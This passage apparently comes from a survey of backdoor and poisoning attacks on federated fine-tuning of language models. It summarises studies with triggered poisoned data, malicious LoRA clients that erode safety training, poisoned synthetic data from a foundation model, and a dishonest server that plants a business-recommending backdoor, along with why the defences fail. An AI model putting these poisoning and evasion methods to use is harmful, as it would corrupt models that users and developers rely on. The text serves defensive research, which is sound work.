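Zhao, Hu and Liu tested the threat described earlier, in which honest clients unknowingly train on poisoned data. Ten clients used LoRA to fine-tune Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on general-knowledge questions for 100 rounds. Each poisoned question contained a trigger, and its answer ended with an invitation to click a malicious link.

When 10% of the data was poisoned and the poisoned examples were spread evenly over all the clients, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5%, depending on the model, the dataset and the trigger. Poisoning 2% of the data gave a success rate above 70%, and the rate levelled off near 95% from about 6%. An everyday English word was about as effective a trigger as rare strings. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly as more of the data was poisoned.

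Averaging gives little protection here because every client's update contains the same poisoned component. If ten clients each move a weight by 0.1 towards the backdoor, their average also moves it by 0.1.

The attack was much weaker when fewer clients held poison. At the same 10% rate, the success rate was below 1% with one client in ten affected and above 60% with four in ten. But the total amount of poison probably changed too. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a matching test in which 10% was the rate within each affected client. If the same was true here, one affected client meant only 1% of all the data was poisoned, and four meant 4%. In that case, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of spreading poison across more clients from the effect of having more of it.

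Spreading the poison across more clients may still help the attacker. On that reading, 2% poison spread over all ten clients worked about as well as 4% confined to four of them, or better. The published figures are too approximate to support a firmer conclusion.

### The backdoor's signal and the limits of outlier detection

To follow how these small contributions add up, Zhao, Hu and Liu defined a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. In each round, they average the affected clients' updates and the clean clients' updates separately. The difference between the two averages gives an estimate of the backdoor's direction. They then split the global update, Δ, into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

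BSNR = ‖Δ along the backdoor direction‖² / ‖the rest of Δ‖²

For example, let the clean clients' average update be (4, 0) and the affected clients' be (4, 3), so that the backdoor direction is (0, 1). If half the clients are affected, the global update is (4, 1.5) and the ratio is 2.25/16, or 0.14. If one client in ten is affected, the global update is (4, 0.3) and the ratio is 0.006. The ratio in this example grows with the square of the affected share, but Zhao, Hu and Liu measured a rise closer to linear for real updates.

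During training, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined for a long time. It can decline even if the backdoor isn't fading, because once the model has learned the backdoor, its loss on poisoned examples is small. These examples then contribute little to the gradient, and affected clients' updates start to look like other clients' updates. The ratio peaked earlier when more clients were affected.

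The ratios were highest when about half the clients held poisoned data. Above that share, the backdoor still worked, but the ratio fell because too few clean clients remained for a reliable comparison. The measure is useful for studying an attack but can't be used to detect one, because it requires knowing which clients hold poisoned data.

Zhao, Hu and Liu also tried three defences. Krum and FreqFed, which groups updates by their frequency patterns, kept the attack's success rate near zero while fewer than half the clients were affected. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before combining them all, did not stop the rate from rising. All three failed when most clients were affected. Defences of this kind look for updates that differ from the majority, and in that case the majority's updates contained the backdoor.

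In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack in a federation of 25 honest clients, with 10% of each client's data poisoned. They used four kinds of trigger on four question-answering datasets. Without a defence, the success rate was at least 78% in 14 of the 16 combinations. The other two combinations, with success rates of 21% and 48%, both used a trigger split between the instruction and the question. On one dataset, they also tested nine models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Success rates ranged from 78% to 99%, with no clear trend by size.

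Krum, trimmed mean and similar rules failed in most of these tests. Zhao and colleagues propose a defence in which clients look for poison in their own data before training. Each client computes a gradient for every example, groups the examples by those gradients and sends a summary of its largest group to the server. The server combines the summaries, and the clients use the result to decide which examples to discard. This defence reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations. It assumes that clients want to remove the poison, which is reasonable for honest companies with contaminated data but not for malicious clients.

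### Malicious clients that fine-tune language models

Malicious clients can also weaken a language model's safety training without using a trigger. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) had honest clients fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on ordinary chatbot conversations while malicious clients trained on harmful answers. On a standard set of harmful requests, the model scored 90.8 out of 100 for safety with no malicious clients, 60.8 with 20% and 45.8 with 50%, using a test that checks for telltale phrases. When a language model judged safety instead, the score fell more steeply, from 75.8 with no malicious clients to 20.8 with 20%.

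The models' general helpfulness changed much less, so a developer who checked only helpfulness could miss the damage. Existing aggregation rules helped little. With 30% malicious clients, the safety score was 51.7 under plain averaging and between 51.5 and 61.7 under seven other rules. Tao and colleagues raised the score to between 84.4 and 91.9 with a small classifier that recognises malicious LoRA updates. They had trained the classifier beforehand on labelled examples of malicious and benign updates, so it may work less well against an unfamiliar attack.

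Backdoors worked less consistently. In *FedGraph*, Chen and colleagues let four of ten clients poison half their data and slightly enlarge their updates. One backdoor, meant to make the model answer with an insult, succeeded 44% to 92% of the time in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 18% to 52% in Qwen2.5-7B and 7% to 38% in Mistral-7B, depending on which of five kinds of trigger was used. Chen and colleagues suggest that federated fine-tuning may give the models too little training to pick up the malicious pattern quickly.

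Their attempt to make the models comply with harmful requests did not produce a clear backdoor. Llama complied with 43% to 57% of requests that contained a trigger, but also with 40% to 47% of those without one. As in Tao and colleagues' experiments, the poison weakened the model's refusals in general.

The undefended models behind these figures seem to have been badly damaged. With plain averaging, perplexity on the ordinary task was about 256,000. A company would probably not deploy such a model, so the experiment is weak evidence that a backdoor can stay hidden in a useful model.

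### A compromised foundation model

A federation can also acquire a backdoor from the model it starts with. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, studied a server that uses a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to generate artificial training data. The server pretrains a smaller model on this data and sends it to the clients. After each round, the server combines what the clients have learned through distillation, which uses the same data to train the global model to imitate the clients' average answers.

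The attacker adds instructions to the server's requests so that some of the artificial examples contain a trigger and a wrong label. All the clients are honest and train on clean data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor succeeded 82% to 96% of the time. A conventional attack from the client side, with tripled updates, succeeded less than 10% of the time when the server selected only some clients each round, and 20% to 64% of the time when all of them took part.

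The backdoor lasted because the server kept using the poisoned data. When Li and colleagues poisoned only the initial pretraining and used clean data for distillation, the backdoor's success rate started high but fell to about 10% by the end of the 50 rounds. When they poisoned only the distillation data, the success rate took about 40 rounds to reach 80%. The clients trained on clean data, so their updates contained little that defences inspecting those updates could detect. In the image tests, the success rate stayed above 43% against each of seven published defences.

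The fading in the first of these tests might not occur if clients train only the last layer. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoors survived when users froze the altered layers, so honest clients who never change those layers might not remove such a backdoor either. None of the federated experiments described here tested this.

### A dishonest server

The server can also poison the finished model directly. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) considered a cloud provider that runs a federation to train a model for medical, legal or mental-health advice. The provider wants the model to recommend a particular business when a user's question contains a trigger. The clients are honest, and the provider never sees their data.

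A simple version of the attack fine-tunes the final model on a small poisoned dataset just before release. Zhu and colleagues tried this with 200 medical questions and answers, 20 of which contained the trigger. When a language model wrote the examples, the backdoor worked 93% of the time, but a language-model judge's score for ordinary answers fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. When the examples came from a public medical dataset, the backdoor worked only 32% of the time. When they came from the clients' own data, it worked 95% of the time and ordinary answers still scored 7.5.

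The server doesn't have the clients' data, but their updates reveal something about it. Zhu and colleagues used the updates to work out which words the clients had probably trained on, then had a language model write new questions and answers around those words. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on this material gave success rates of 90% to 100%, with little loss of quality on ordinary questions. The attack worked both when clients trained all the weights and when they used LoRA. The LoRA matrices had a rank of 1,024 (compared with 4 in Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiments) because clients had trouble training with ranks of 256 or less. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work with the small adapters that many federations would use.

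Zhu and colleagues poisoned only the final model because they expected later updates from honest clients to weaken any earlier poisoning. The final model isn't combined with other clients' updates or trained further before release, so the attack is ordinary fine-tuning by someone who chooses all the data. This may explain why 20 examples with the trigger were enough in the simple version of the attack. Secure aggregation would make the clients' data harder to reconstruct, but it wouldn't stop the server from altering the model after combining their updates.
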